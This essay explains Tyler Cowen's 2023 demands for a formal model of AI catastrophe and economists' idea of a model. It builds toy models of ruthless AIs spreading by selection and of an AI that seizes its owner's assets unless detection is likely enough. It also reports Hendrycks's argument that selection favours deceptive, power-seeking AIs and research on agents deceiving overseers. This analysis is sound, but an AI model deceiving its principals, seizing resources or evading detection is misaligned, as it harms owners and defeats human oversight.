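# What economists meant in 2023 by demanding a formal model of AI catastrophe

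## Who asked for a model in 2023, and in what words

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control of its own future. Most people who write about this risk are concerned mainly with misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. They argue roughly that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, and that nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system the goals its makers intend. A very capable system with other goals, they argue, would have reason to take power and resources away from humans, since these help with almost any goal.

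By 2023 these writers had been making the argument for about twenty years, mostly in essays, books and online forums. In April and May of that year, the economist Tyler Cowen asked them three times for a formal model, which is a set of assumptions stated in mathematics, together with the conclusions that follow from them. He worded the request differently each time, and an answer that satisfies one wording can miss another completely.

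Jon Hartley introduced Cowen on a Hoover Institution podcast as a professor of economics at George Mason University, faculty director of the Mercatus Center and co-founder, with Alex Tabarrok, of the blog Marginal Revolution. Two of the three requests appeared on that blog. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said he had “never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world”.

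Cowen was addressing a loose group of people. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz are bloggers with large followings among the self-described rationalists around the forum LessWrong. Cowen took them seriously. In early April, on Marginal Revolution (2023), he quoted a LessWrong comment that credited the rationalists and their allies with a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he called the influence of these movements “truly remarkable”. He was also already arguing with Alexander, who noted at the start of the month, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, that Cowen had replied to his criticism of Cowen's opinions on AI and that he had responded in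 turn.

Cowen and the people who announced that AI would probably go badly wrong differed mostly in how confident they were. He could grant that it might and still object to their saying it probably would.

### The post to Dan Hendrycks

In the spring of 2023, Hendrycks released a paper arguing that competition among companies and armed forces would act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on organisms, and that the systems that spread would tend to be those that deceive and gain power. Cowen replied in early April in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, whose title continues with “Model this!”. He called Hendrycks a serious person, reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and wrote that he did not understand why Hendrycks found his own paper so persuasive.

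Cowen objected that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, so a paper that borrows from the first to predict the behaviour of firms and machines could have contained one. He wanted a model in which many people decide separately which AI systems to use, recommend and pay for. It would include their tendency to favour AI that pleases them, and their ability to set terms for an AI's work as an employer does for staff. Hendrycks had touched on such matters in places, but Cowen found no clear account of human choices in the paper. Where it discussed incentives in a decentralised setting, he found mostly two odd anecdotes, one about a dog that pushed children into the Seine in order to rescue them, and the other the well-known story about cobras in India, which he thought was probably false.

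Economists would describe what Cowen was asking for as a model of agents who choose under constraints. An agent is anyone or anything that makes choices, and a constraint is a limit on what an agent can do, such as a budget, a technology or the threat of punishment. Cowen did not use the word "constraint" in the post, but he gave an example when he wrote that if AI systems shirk altogether, people might stop investing in them.

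He invited readers to leave references in the comments, and asked Hendrycks whether he had built such models and “simply not shown them to us”. He did not ask Hendrycks to publish in a journal or fit a model to data, though he did want better examples than the dog. He admitted that plenty of his own papers were strings of verbal arguments. He also gave a constructive reason for the exercise: a properly specified model might help people find “outs”, or ways of escaping the bad result. This reason is easy to miss because the post's tone is teasing (it ends with an offer to talk Hendrycks down to 79%).

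In the post, Cowen also asked how "secure, robust, and validated" a model must be before a well-known figure in the field feels justified in publicly announcing a number like 80%. That question is about conduct, so Hendrycks would still have needed to answer it even if he had written down a good model.

### The question put to GPT-4

Cowen made his second request on 10 or 11 April, judging by its place between Monday's and Tuesday's links in Marginal Revolution's archive. He put it first to GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released the month before. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, he asked for the leading attempt at a canonical paper on AGI risk in a leading science journal, “refereed of course”, meaning that independent specialists had assessed it before the journal accepted it. The paper was to contain “a formal model or calibration of some sort”. Calibrating a model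 means setting its parameters to numbers taken from data or other studies.

Cowen added a condition that the first post lacks, which was that the paper had to work towards the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. A refereed model in which humans keep control would therefore not have counted, however good it was. He wanted to know whether anyone had made the affirmative case in its strongest scientific form.

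GPT-4's answer listed two works, but neither matched Cowen's request. A 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues concerns people misusing AI far more than AI systems with goals of their own, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a book, not a paper. Cowen took the answer to be close to “nothing, there is no such paper”. A chatbot's failure to find a paper is weak evidence, but he had also asked a number of “people who ought to know”, and none gave him a concrete answer; one wrote back “zero”. He had also never seen Alexander or Mowshowitz point to such a paper or complain that there was none.

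He was flexible about publication. He suggested *Nature* or *Science*, then a lesser journal, and said that authors who thought the top journals closed or unfair could post their paper online with the referees' reports. Even a good example of a rejected paper would have interested him, so he seems to have cared about specialists' written criticism at least as much as about publication in a journal. Perhaps we shouldn't read too much into his choice of *Nature* and *Science*, since within a day or so he was asking on Marginal Revolution whether either had a paper on “date me” documents, which are personal ads posted online. He thought a young reader ought to infer something from the absence of papers modeling AI catastrophe, but granted that “none of this means the claims about extreme risk are wrong”.

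At the end he linked three papers that he had looked at and said were not “close to counting for my search”. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the argument into six premises, assigns each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies them to get a probability of catastrophe by 2070. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, argues in prose, citing machine-learning research, that current training methods could produce systems that deceive their trainers and seek power. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and colleagues, is a research agenda for making machine-learning systems safer.

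Cowen did not explain what each of the three lacked. It is easy to see why the last did not count, since a research agenda does not try to show that the risk is high. But Carlsmith's report states its premises, puts numbers on them and derives a result. Cowen evidently did not consider that a model, though many people would.

Ngo, who then worked on the governance team at OpenAI, replied in the comments, and Cowen reprinted the reply on Marginal Revolution. Ngo agreed that researchers on alignment (the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) should have clarified their arguments in more formal papers, and his own paper was under review at a machine-learning conference. But he did not think that a formal model would shed much light. He thus accepted only part of Cowen's request, which had treated scientific papers and mathematical models as a single thing.

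### The EconTalk interview

Cowen made the third request in a conversation with Russ Roberts, a fellow economist who hosts the podcast EconTalk. The episode, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came out on 15 May. According to its description, which Cowen reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that the “worriers” need to make a more convincing case and that they are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state for the sake of a risk that is far from certain.

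Tyler Cowen's passages about models circulated on forums within the communities he was criticising. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* (existential risk), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes two of them. Cowen was responding to a complaint he attributed to Yudkowsky's side, that they had been writing up their concerns for twenty years and nobody listened. He replied that he had been inviting them to join the discourse of science. He had asked well-informed people for an “actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end”. For COVID and climate change, he said, anyone can look at such models, and researchers test them against data. For AGI, as far as he could tell, “there isn't a single model done”. He then said, “Show us your models. Let us see their assumptions and let's talk about those.”

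This claim is broader than his April one, which was that he had found no refereed paper with a formal model or calibration that pointed to high risk. He now said he had found no model at all, refereed or not. If multiplying six conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith's report does, counts as mathematics, the broader claim was wrong when he made it, because he had linked that report five weeks earlier. The claim holds only in a narrower sense of "model", and he did not say in these passages which sense he meant.

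His listeners noticed the gap. The forum post links to a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. The bet was whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an actual mathematical model of the risk. His acknowledgment was probably the only workable test. One commenter offered Carlsmith's report but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another had already built a small simulation in which the alignment of AI systems rises at first, then falls rapidly once their skill at deception exceeds humans' ability to oversee them. The commenter thought it too simple to be strong evidence, sent it to Cowen, and reported that he agreed, finding it cool but not actual evidence.

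We have only a one-line, second-hand account of that exchange, but it suggests that Cowen wanted more than he had asked for on the podcast. The simulation was mathematical and described a process by which things go wrong, so he most likely wanted a connection to data as well.

### Whether other economists made the same demand

The evidence shows only Cowen making the demand. Roberts hosted him, but the episode's description attributes the call for a better case to Cowen, not Roberts.

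Robin Hanson made a different complaint when he argued with worried readers on his blog Overcoming Bias at around this time. He is the other economist most likely to have asked for a model, since he is also at George Mason, is sceptical of AI catastrophe, and had debated Yudkowsky years earlier on whether a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. One reader contrasted Hanson's view from the broad sweep of history with Yudkowsky's more concrete view of specific risks. Hanson answered that nobody had yet seen a concrete example of the systems in question, so any supposedly concrete view of them had to rest on abstractions at some distance from real systems. A formal model would not obviously have helped with that, because it would have been another abstraction.

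It is therefore more accurate to call this one economist's demand than a demand by economists. It is characteristic of the profession because of what Cowen meant by "model", at least in the post to Hendrycks.

### Four requests in three texts

Cowen's three texts contain four separate requests, and he never lists them side by side.

| Request | Post to Hendrycks, early April | GPT-4 post, 10 or 11 April | EconTalk passages, 15 May |
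|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit assumptions | Yes | Yes, through a “formal model” | Yes, in so many words |
| Agents who choose under constraints | Yes, the main point | No | No |
| Numbers tested against data | No | In part: calibration would do instead of a formal model | Yes, by comparison with COVID and climate |
| Refereed publication | No | Yes | No |

A single piece of work can meet any one of these demands and fail the rest. Carlsmith's report has explicit premises, but it contains no agents whose choices respond to one another, and its probabilities are his own judgements. Ngo's paper was under peer review and contained no formal model. An economist could write down a game between an AI developer and its AI system, with every assumption stated and every choice explained, and still have no data to test it on, because nobody has observed the event it describes.

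Calibration and testing also differ more than the table suggests. Calibrating a model means putting numbers from the world into it, while testing it means comparing its output with observations that did not go into it. The April request was for calibration and the May request was for testing, which is much harder for a catastrophe that has not happened.

The request for agents that make choices appears clearly only in the first text. When Cowen questioned GPT-4 a few days later, he asked it to answer as an expert in computer science and possibly in population ecology or systems theory, and did not mention economics. A population ecologist's model may contain no choices, since the standard equations for predators and prey track only how many there are of each. Such a model could have met the request in the second text without answering his objection to Hendrycks. Scientists in many fields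 might have made the other three requests, but an economist would think first of the one about choices under constraints.

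## What economists expect a model to contain

An argument needs more than numbers to count as a model in the economist's sense. In *Economic Models* (1978), the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian called a model “a story with a specified structure”. The structure is a list of assumptions exact enough for mathematics, and the story explains what the symbols stand for, such as firms, prices or information. They thought that anyone who builds an economic model asks what would happen under certain conditions, and specifies those conditions exactly enough that the answer follows by deduction alone.

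Some calculations about AI risk come close to this. Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), a blog post replying to Cowen's post on Hendrycks, recommends an equation by Rohit Krishnan. Krishnan multiplies nine factors, which he assumes are independent, to arrive at “Scary AI”. He copied the form of the Drake equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy.

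Economists expect a model to include how people respond, because their responses can reverse a prediction. A chain of probabilities doesn't account for people buying less AI, paying for more oversight or switching to a rival product if the danger grows.

### The parts of a model, in a market for used cars

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars has all the parts economists expect in a model and needs very little mathematics. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Robert Sugden analyzed it to find out what people can learn about real markets from such models. Sugden builds economic models himself, and he admits to slight doubt about whether they help.

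Akerlof begins with his assumptions. Cars differ only in quality, and every quality from worthless up to some maximum is equally common. Buyers value any car at one and a half times what it is worth to its present owner, so every car ought to change hands. Buyers and owners both want as much value as they can get. The constraint is that buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, while each owner knows the quality of his own car.

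Suppose the best car is worth $10,000 to its owner and the going price is $6,000. Owners whose cars are worth more than $6,000 keep them. The rest offer theirs for sale, so the average car on offer is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer, and nobody will pay $6,000 for it. If the price drops to $4,000, owners whose cars are worth more than that keep them too, and the average car still on offer is worth $3,000 to a buyer. Whatever the price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

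An equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own choice, given what the others do. In a used-car market, for example, owners of good cars may not offer them and buyers may not bid, because an owner who offered one couldn't get a fair price and a buyer who bid would overpay.

Akerlof then changes one assumption, so that owners know as little about their cars as buyers do. The average car is worth $5,000 to an owner and $7,500 to a buyer, and they trade at a price in between. Since he changed nothing else, the difference in knowledge must have caused the collapse within the model. Akerlof then describes guarantees, brand names and the certification of doctors as institutions that counteract the problem. These are the kind of “outs” Cowen hoped a model of AI risk might reveal.

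Agents in a model need not be clever. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, Sugden's other example, they can be coins. The reader scatters pennies and dimes over a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty, and sets a rule, such as that at least a third of a coin's neighbours must be of its own kind. Any coin that fails the rule moves to the nearest square where it would meet it, until every coin does. Sugden ran this on a computer and confirmed Schelling's result that the pennies and dimes end up in sharply separate areas even when the rule is quite mild. So economists are open to gloomy conclusions, and to outcomes that nobody intended, but they want a model to show the steps that lead there.

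### How false the assumptions may be

No real car market looks like Akerlof's. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain. In a passage that Gibbard and Varian quote, he says that assumptions need only be “sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand”. For example, we can assume a vacuum when a heavy ball falls from a roof, but not when a feather does. A 2006 post with the same title on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, presents Friedman as a pragmatist who wanted many kinds of evidence and would not reject a model because it conflicted with one of his prejudices.

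Gibbard and Varian accept part of this but object that economists often use a model to predict what will happen in a new situation, where it has no record of success. To trust it there, one has to believe that its conclusions are roughly right because its assumptions are roughly right. An AI catastrophe would be about as new as a situation can be, so Friedman's test cannot be applied and a reader has to judge the model by its assumptions. When Cowen asked on EconTalk to see the worriers' assumptions, he was closer to Gibbard and Varian than to Friedman.

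They also distinguish two reasons for getting the world wrong in a model. In an approximation, the modeller distorts as little as possible while keeping the mathematics manageable. In a caricature, the modeller distorts on purpose, to isolate one cause. Michael Spence wanted to know how far a degree merely signals ability to employers, so he began with a model in which education teaches nothing useful. A modeller can check a caricature by building several others that distort the same feature in quite different ways. If they all lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion is robust, however badly any one of them fits the facts.

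Dani Rodrik gives a similar rule in his book *Economics Rules* (2015). He calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would change the conclusion substantially, and he thinks these are the ones worth arguing about. The size of the buyers' premium is critical in the used-car market, because the whole market would survive if buyers valued a car at more than twice its worth to the owner, instead of one and a half times. Rodrik also warns against treating one model as the only one. He says economists have a large collection of models, and much of their skill lies in choosing one whose critical assumptions fit the case.

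Sugden is more doubtful about what a model proves. Akerlof implicitly claims that bad cars drive out good ones, that sellers know more than buyers, and that the buyers' ignorance causes the collapse in quality. His model supports only the last claim. The other two need observation, and Akerlof offers hardly any for the used-car market beyond a remark about what people say over lunch. Sugden concludes that applying a model to the real world requires an inductive leap, which is safer the more believable the model's imagined world is. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe, because nobody can observe the outcome. At best, one could look for the causes, such as AI systems that deceive their users or copy themselves, and use a model to argue that these would lead to disaster.

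Sugden picked out Akerlof's and Schelling's models as theory at its best, but he points out that neither economist proposed a testable hypothesis. The two models would therefore not have met Cowen's request on EconTalk for testing against data, though they would have met the one he made to Hendrycks.

Some economic models trace formal relations between concepts, yield no empirical conclusion, and are not about the world even indirectly. Sugden (2023) discusses them in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*. Aydinonat, in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, treats models as arguments and as tools for arguing. On that view, a verbal argument and a model seem to differ only in degree.

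Economists calibrate a model late in this process, if at all. To calibrate the used-car model, they would find a study of how much more buyers value cars than owners do, replace one and a half with that number, and calculate how many cars sell. The model would then predict the size of the effect as well as its direction. Gibbard and Varian observe that economists who want to explain something they have noticed casually, such as segregated housing, skip measurement entirely and prefer a simple model that people can grasp.

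In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, an essay from the early 1990s, Paul Krugman explained why economists insist on a model, even one that may be false, untested and uncalibrated. In the 1940s and 1950s, economists such as Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued in prose that a country may stay poor because no modern factory is profitable unless others are built at the same time. The profession lost interest because these writers did not put large-scale production into a formal model and their successors could not see how to. Interest revived decades later, when economists found a way to model it. Krugman compared the episode to European maps of Africa, which lost much of their detail about the interior, some of it true, as mapmakers became stricter about evidence. He still thought modelling was worth the loss. But on his account economists ignored a good idea for a generation because it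 lacked a model, so an idea's lack of a model is evidence about the profession's habits as well as about the idea.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, rests his case on the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, overriding what developers intend, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, without implying a conscious motive. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without work.

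Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, none of which involves genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He expects AIs to meet all three conditions because they will differ in their goals and ability to plan, developers build new versions from old ones and imitate their competitors, and customers will prefer some systems to others. Web browsers have already gone through something similar. Internet Explorer died out although Microsoft had pushed it on users, and Microsoft's replacement runs on the same technology as the rival browser Chrome.

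AIs are more likely to spread if they are useful, but also if they merely appear useful, are hard to switch off, or are good at acquiring resources. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second company's AI has all the first one's options and some illegal ones, so it will tend to win business. Competition also pushes companies to stop checking their AIs' work, because checking slows them down. These changes could happen fast, since an AI generation may take minutes while a human one takes decades.

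He then considers why evolution might make AIs kind to humans, as it has made some animals cooperate, and finds little reason to expect it. Animals return favours when they expect to need each other again, but humans may soon have nothing to offer AIs. Animals help their relatives, but an AI's nearest relatives are other AIs. Groups that cooperate outcompete groups that don't, but a group of only AIs may outcompete one that has to support humans. A population of altruists is also usually unstable, because a few selfish newcomers can exploit it and multiply.

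His conclusions are more guarded than the 80% figure suggests. He mostly writes that these things could happen or are likely, and he spends much of the paper on remedies such as better training objectives, internal constraints and institutions. In June 2023 he and his co-authors restated the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which draws heavily on the earlier paper.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population, as the formal justification for Lewontin's conditions. If you know how fast each type multiplies, you can use the equation to calculate how the mixture will change, and it applies equally to lions, browsers and bank accounts. But you can't use it to work out which type multiplies faster. Hendrycks relies on prose and examples for that, and Cowen wanted this part of the argument to model people's choices.

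Cowen was a little unfair about what Hendrycks's paper lacks. At least in the revised version, usefulness to the user comes first in its list of traits that help an AI spread. The paper also follows the examples of the dog and the cobras with a real case from machine learning, in which an AI in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit the same three targets because it scored more that way than by finishing the course. But the paper doesn't weigh people's preference for helpful AIs against the traits that work against people.

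### People copy the AIs that please them

Cowen asked for two additions to any model of the AI Darwinian process. One was that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He wrote no equations, but a minimal version takes only a few lines.

Suppose that at the start one AI in a hundred is ruthless and the rest are pleasing. People copy the pleasing AIs, multiplying their number by 1.2 each round, where a round might be a year or a product cycle. They keep the ruthless AIs they have and make no more of them, but the ruthless AIs copy themselves at a rate *s* that no human has chosen, so their number grows by a factor of 1.0 + *s* each round.

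The ratio of ruthless to pleasing AIs begins at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies it by (1 + *s*)/1.2. With *s* = 0.3, that factor is about 1.083. After *t* rounds the ratio has been multiplied by 1.083 to the power *t*, so the two types are equally common when that number reaches 99, after about 58 rounds. The change is hard to see for a long time. The ruthless share is 1.08% after one round and still only 10% after thirty, but it rises by two percentage points a round as it nears 50%.

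When *s* is below 0.2, the share of ruthless AIs falls instead. If *s* is 0.1, about one AI in 15,000 is ruthless after the same 58 rounds. In evolutionary terms, a population of pleasing AIs is stable against ruthless newcomers when *s* is below 0.2 and unstable when it is above. The starting share affects only the timing. If one AI in a thousand is ruthless at the start, ruthless AIs take 87 rounds to become half the population.

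So far the model seems to support Cowen, because ruthlessness has to bring an advantage large enough to outweigh people's taste for pleasant AIs. Changing one assumption, as Akerlof did, weakens that support. Hendrycks had said that an AI may spread by only appearing useful. If ruthless AIs always pass for pleasing ones, people copy them just as eagerly, the type multiplies by 1.2 + *s*, and its share grows for any *s* above zero. If they get half as much copying as the pleasing ones, *s* has to exceed 0.1. Ruthless AIs could also get copied without deceiving anyone, because some owners may want a ruthless AI as long as it is ruthless to other people. Cowen raised this possibility himself when he wondered whether finance bots would be the ones to end the world, though he said that he did not look for ruthlessness in his own research assistants. In Rodrik's terms, the assumption that people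 can tell the types apart and dislike the ruthless one is critical.

The little model also shows that a falling share may not be much comfort. With *s* = 0.1, the one ruthless AI has become about 250 after 58 rounds, while the pleasing ones have gone from 99 to nearly four million. If the danger depends on whether ruthless AIs dominate the economy, humans are safe. If a few hundred of them can do the damage, they are not. (The numbers also grow without limit, which no real population does, since computers cost money.)

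An economist would still complain that the model assumes the 1.2 instead of deriving it. A fuller model would derive it from what buyers want and can observe, and would let them buy less when AIs disappoint them. Economists do have models that combine selection and choice. Gibbard and Varian mention a class of evolutionary models in which firms are poor at maximising profit, but the survival of the fittest makes the industry behave in the long run much as if they were good at it.

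### People can write contracts with AIs

Cowen's other addition came from principal-agent theory. In a principal-agent model, one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose effort or aims it cannot fully observe. Cowen thought people could, for some time, make contracts with AIs much as they do with one another.

In a simple example, an owner puts an AI in charge of a small business. The AI produces output worth 100 if it makes an effort and 40 if it doesn't. The effort costs it 30, say in computing time that it would have put to other uses. The owner can't see whether it is making the effort. A flat wage would give the AI no reason to do so, because it would get the wage either way. So the owner lets the AI keep whatever it produces and charges it a fixed fee of 50. If it makes the effort, it has 100 − 30 − 50 = 20 left. If it doesn't, it has 40 − 50 = −10. If it turns the contract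 down, it has 0. The AI's best choice is therefore to accept the contract and make the effort, and the owner gets the same effort as if he could watch it.

Economists call this a first-best result, and Cowen suggested that people might achieve it with risk-neutral AIs, which care only about the average outcome. Suppose that effort yields 150 or 50 with equal chances. After its costs and the fee, the AI ends up with 70 or −30. The average is still 20, so a risk-neutral AI accepts. A risk-averse AI would want protection against the bad outcome, and the owner could offer it by taking a percentage of the output instead of the fee. But that weakens the AI's incentive to work. If the owner takes 60%, the AI ends up with 10 on average when it works and 16 when it doesn't, so it shirks. This is roughly what Cowen meant when he wrote that risk-averse AIs would shirk too much “in the final equilibrium”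 but still do a fair amount of work.

In this version the worst that an AI can do is shirk. Let it instead default on the fee and make off with assets of the owner's worth 200. If it gets away with this, it has its 100 of output, less 30 for effort, plus the 200, which makes 270. If the owner catches it, it ends up with a loss of 100. Write *q* for the chance that it gets caught. Honesty pays 20, so the AI keeps to the contract only if

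270 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* < 20,

which means that *q* must be greater than 250/370, or about 68%. The same calculation with other numbers gives very different answers:

| Assets the AI can take | Its loss when caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (it only keeps the fee) | 100 | 29% |
| 200 | 100 | 68% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 94% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |

The arithmetic suggests a few ways to keep the AI honest. Harsher penalties help, if someone can impose them. Better pay helps a little. If the owner cuts the fee from 50 to 20, so that honesty leaves the AI with 50, the chance of detection needed to keep it honest falls from 68% to 59%. Keeping valuable assets out of its reach helps a lot. But an AI that could take enough to put itself beyond punishment would face no real chance of loss, and no fee, however low, would keep it honest. Economists have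 since built fuller models of AIs that can either trade or seize.

None of this shows whether the probability of doom is 80% or 5%, but it gives the two sides narrower questions to argue about. Someone who shares Hendrycks's pessimism has to explain why *s* will exceed the threshold set by human taste, or why the chance of detection will be too low, and a sceptic has to explain why not. Some evidence bears on these questions. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026), for example, lists reasons why nobody can fully observe an agent built on a language model, and cites research in which such agents disclosed information selectively or deceived their overseers. But the model takes both numbers as given, and it also assumes that the AI wants the 200 in the first place. People who think the real problem is where such wants come from say that a model like this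 misses the point.

### What the principal-agent literature had already shown

Researchers had applied economists' tools to this subject some years before Cowen's post. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared the instructions people give an AI to human contracts, most of which do not cover every contingency. They proposed borrowing from legal and economic research on how people cope with the gaps.

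A year later, Hanson used the principal-agent literature to argue against alarm in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), an Overcoming Bias post replying to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a gradual catastrophe in which AIs pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or a low number of complaints, until these no longer match what people want, while influence-seeking systems entrench themselves. Hanson read this as a claim about agency rents, the extra that an agent can earn because its principal can't see everything it knows and does. He thought it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. For Christiano to be right, they would have to grow so much faster that people ended up far worse off than without AI, and Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support that.

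Hanson wrote that economists had found many things that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results and agents who can easily coordinate. They had not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, “all else equal”. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the rents those agents earn are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king who needs people to run his kingdom. It is far from obvious that the king would do worse with abler ministers, and Hanson suspected he would do better.

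This conclusion depends heavily on the condition “all else equal.” In the fee example, a more intelligent AI behaves no worse if it faces the same odds of detection and the same temptations. But intelligence would probably change the odds, and Hanson himself lists hidden actions among the things that make agency harder. Stuart Armstrong made a related objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He argued that agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals that stop them. Armstrong did not think we could count on these against powerful AIs, though he said the question needed its own study.

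Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then reviewed the literature and consulted several economists who work on contracts. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), they concluded that existing results provide little evidence either way. Christiano told them that his story did not need enormous rents. AIs might earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence, and use it later against human interests. Principal-agent models can help estimate the rents, but they do not cover what the agent does with them afterwards. For example, if an employee buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, the harm is not an agency rent.

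In the scenario that Carlier and Davidson associate with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, by contrast, an AI does something catastrophic that its owner never imagined it could do. Most principal-agent models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so the modest rents in those models are no evidence against it. A few economists have built models with an ignorant principal, but the harm then follows almost directly from that assumption. For Carlier and Davidson, the uncertainty is in the assumptions, not in the steps from assumptions to outcome. The same is true of the example above, where the algebra is easy but *q* is hard to know.

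Carlier and Davidson also found the literature badly matched to the problem. They say they searched extensively, but they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Small changes to the models' assumptions can alter the result completely. Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought this reasonable while AIs are about as capable as people, partly because people would stop using AIs that broke their contracts. Cowen made a similar point when he said that people might stop investing in AIs that shirk. One commenter doubted that people would notice in time. Another said that a contract with an AI is a metaphor for setting its motives, in which case it enforces itself. Carlier and Davidson worried less about wages, since an AI might value computing time as people value pay.

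The claim about the two papers is hard to check. The note recommending the post to LessWrong readers praised it but pointed out that it did not describe how the search was done, although much of its conclusion depends on what the search did not find. An early version of the post said that AI agents would inevitably extract some rents. After Wei Dai, a reader, pointed to a standard model with imperfect monitoring and no rents, the post was changed to say that AI agents could extract them.

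Carlier and Davidson thought that new agency models, designed for AI, could show how large the rents might be, which matters because an AI would get rich through rents. Rents would be higher if monitoring were harder or tasks more complex, but competition would lower them because copying an AI is far easier than training another worker.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had not called the literature strong evidence against high rents, but had said that people who think AI is radically different should have to argue for it. He wrote that people can complain about any theory that its results depend on its assumptions, and that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow almost directly from its assumptions. He added that people who think ignorance of an agent's options is so important should build the models and contribute them to the literature.

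There was a little experimental work by the summer of 2023. According to an abstract posted in the comments on Hanson's piece, Phelps and Ranson gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and found that both sometimes overrode the aims of the person they were shopping for. This confirms that principal-agent conflict can arise with an AI, but shopping decisions are weak evidence about *q* when the stakes are high.

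Hanson also advised Carlier and Davidson to think about a strange future by looking for similar strange things in the past. In a footnote, they suggested military security, where guards have killed the leaders they were protecting. They thought it matched many AI scenarios more closely than the usual comparison to an employer and employee. They wanted to know what had made such betrayals likely and how rulers had guarded against them.

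## The view that the request was a fair standard

Cowen complained that people were announcing an enormous danger without giving outsiders an argument they could examine and criticise. He did not say that the argument had to be mathematical. Scientists routinely ask one another for arguments that others can examine, and some of the people he was criticising thought he had a point.

### A high probability should have a mechanism

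In the GPT-4 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that if the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 80% or “even 30 percent”, it must be possible to demonstrate the basic mechanics in some kind of model. He did not explain why, but his rough reasoning was probably that a one-in-a-million disaster may need a coincidence nobody could describe in advance, while a disaster with a 30% chance probably comes from a fairly ordinary process. On that view, anyone who is confident about the process should be able to write it down.

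This argument works better against a 99% estimate of the chance of catastrophe than against a 30% estimate. Nobody can reach 99% without believing they know roughly what will happen, but a person can reach 30% because they can't predict events and so can't rule out a bad ending. Cowen partly allowed for this difference, since he expected clarity mainly if the more extreme views were correct.

In the discussion under *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, one commenter imagined a request ten million years ago for a model showing that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten those of ground sloths. The apes lived on another continent, a ground sloth could crush one in a fight, and there was no trend to extrapolate. The commenter would have had to make up a story in which the apes invent weapons, and they doubted that this was what Cowen meant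 by a model.

Still, someone could have written down the mechanics of extinction. Suppose a population of sloths can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters kill a fraction *h* of it each year. If *h* stays above 3%, the sloths die out. The model is sound, and an observer could use it to know what to watch for. But nobody could have known ten million years ago whether *h* would be zero or 5%, so the model would have left the probability of extinction as uncertain as before. Cowen was probably right that the mechanics can be demonstrated for AI too, but a demonstration would not have settled his disagreement with Hendrycks about the 80%.

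### Models may reveal ways out

Cowen also hoped that a model would help people find “outs”. *The Selfish Machine*, a later reply to Hendrycks in a special issue on AI safety, is a fair example of how this can happen. It examines when selection among AIs would favour selfish traits. If people plan which AIs to build and copy, much as breeders do with domestic animals, even a ruthless market may not favour the selfish ones. But the paper agrees with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they end up “going feral” and reproduce without human supervision.

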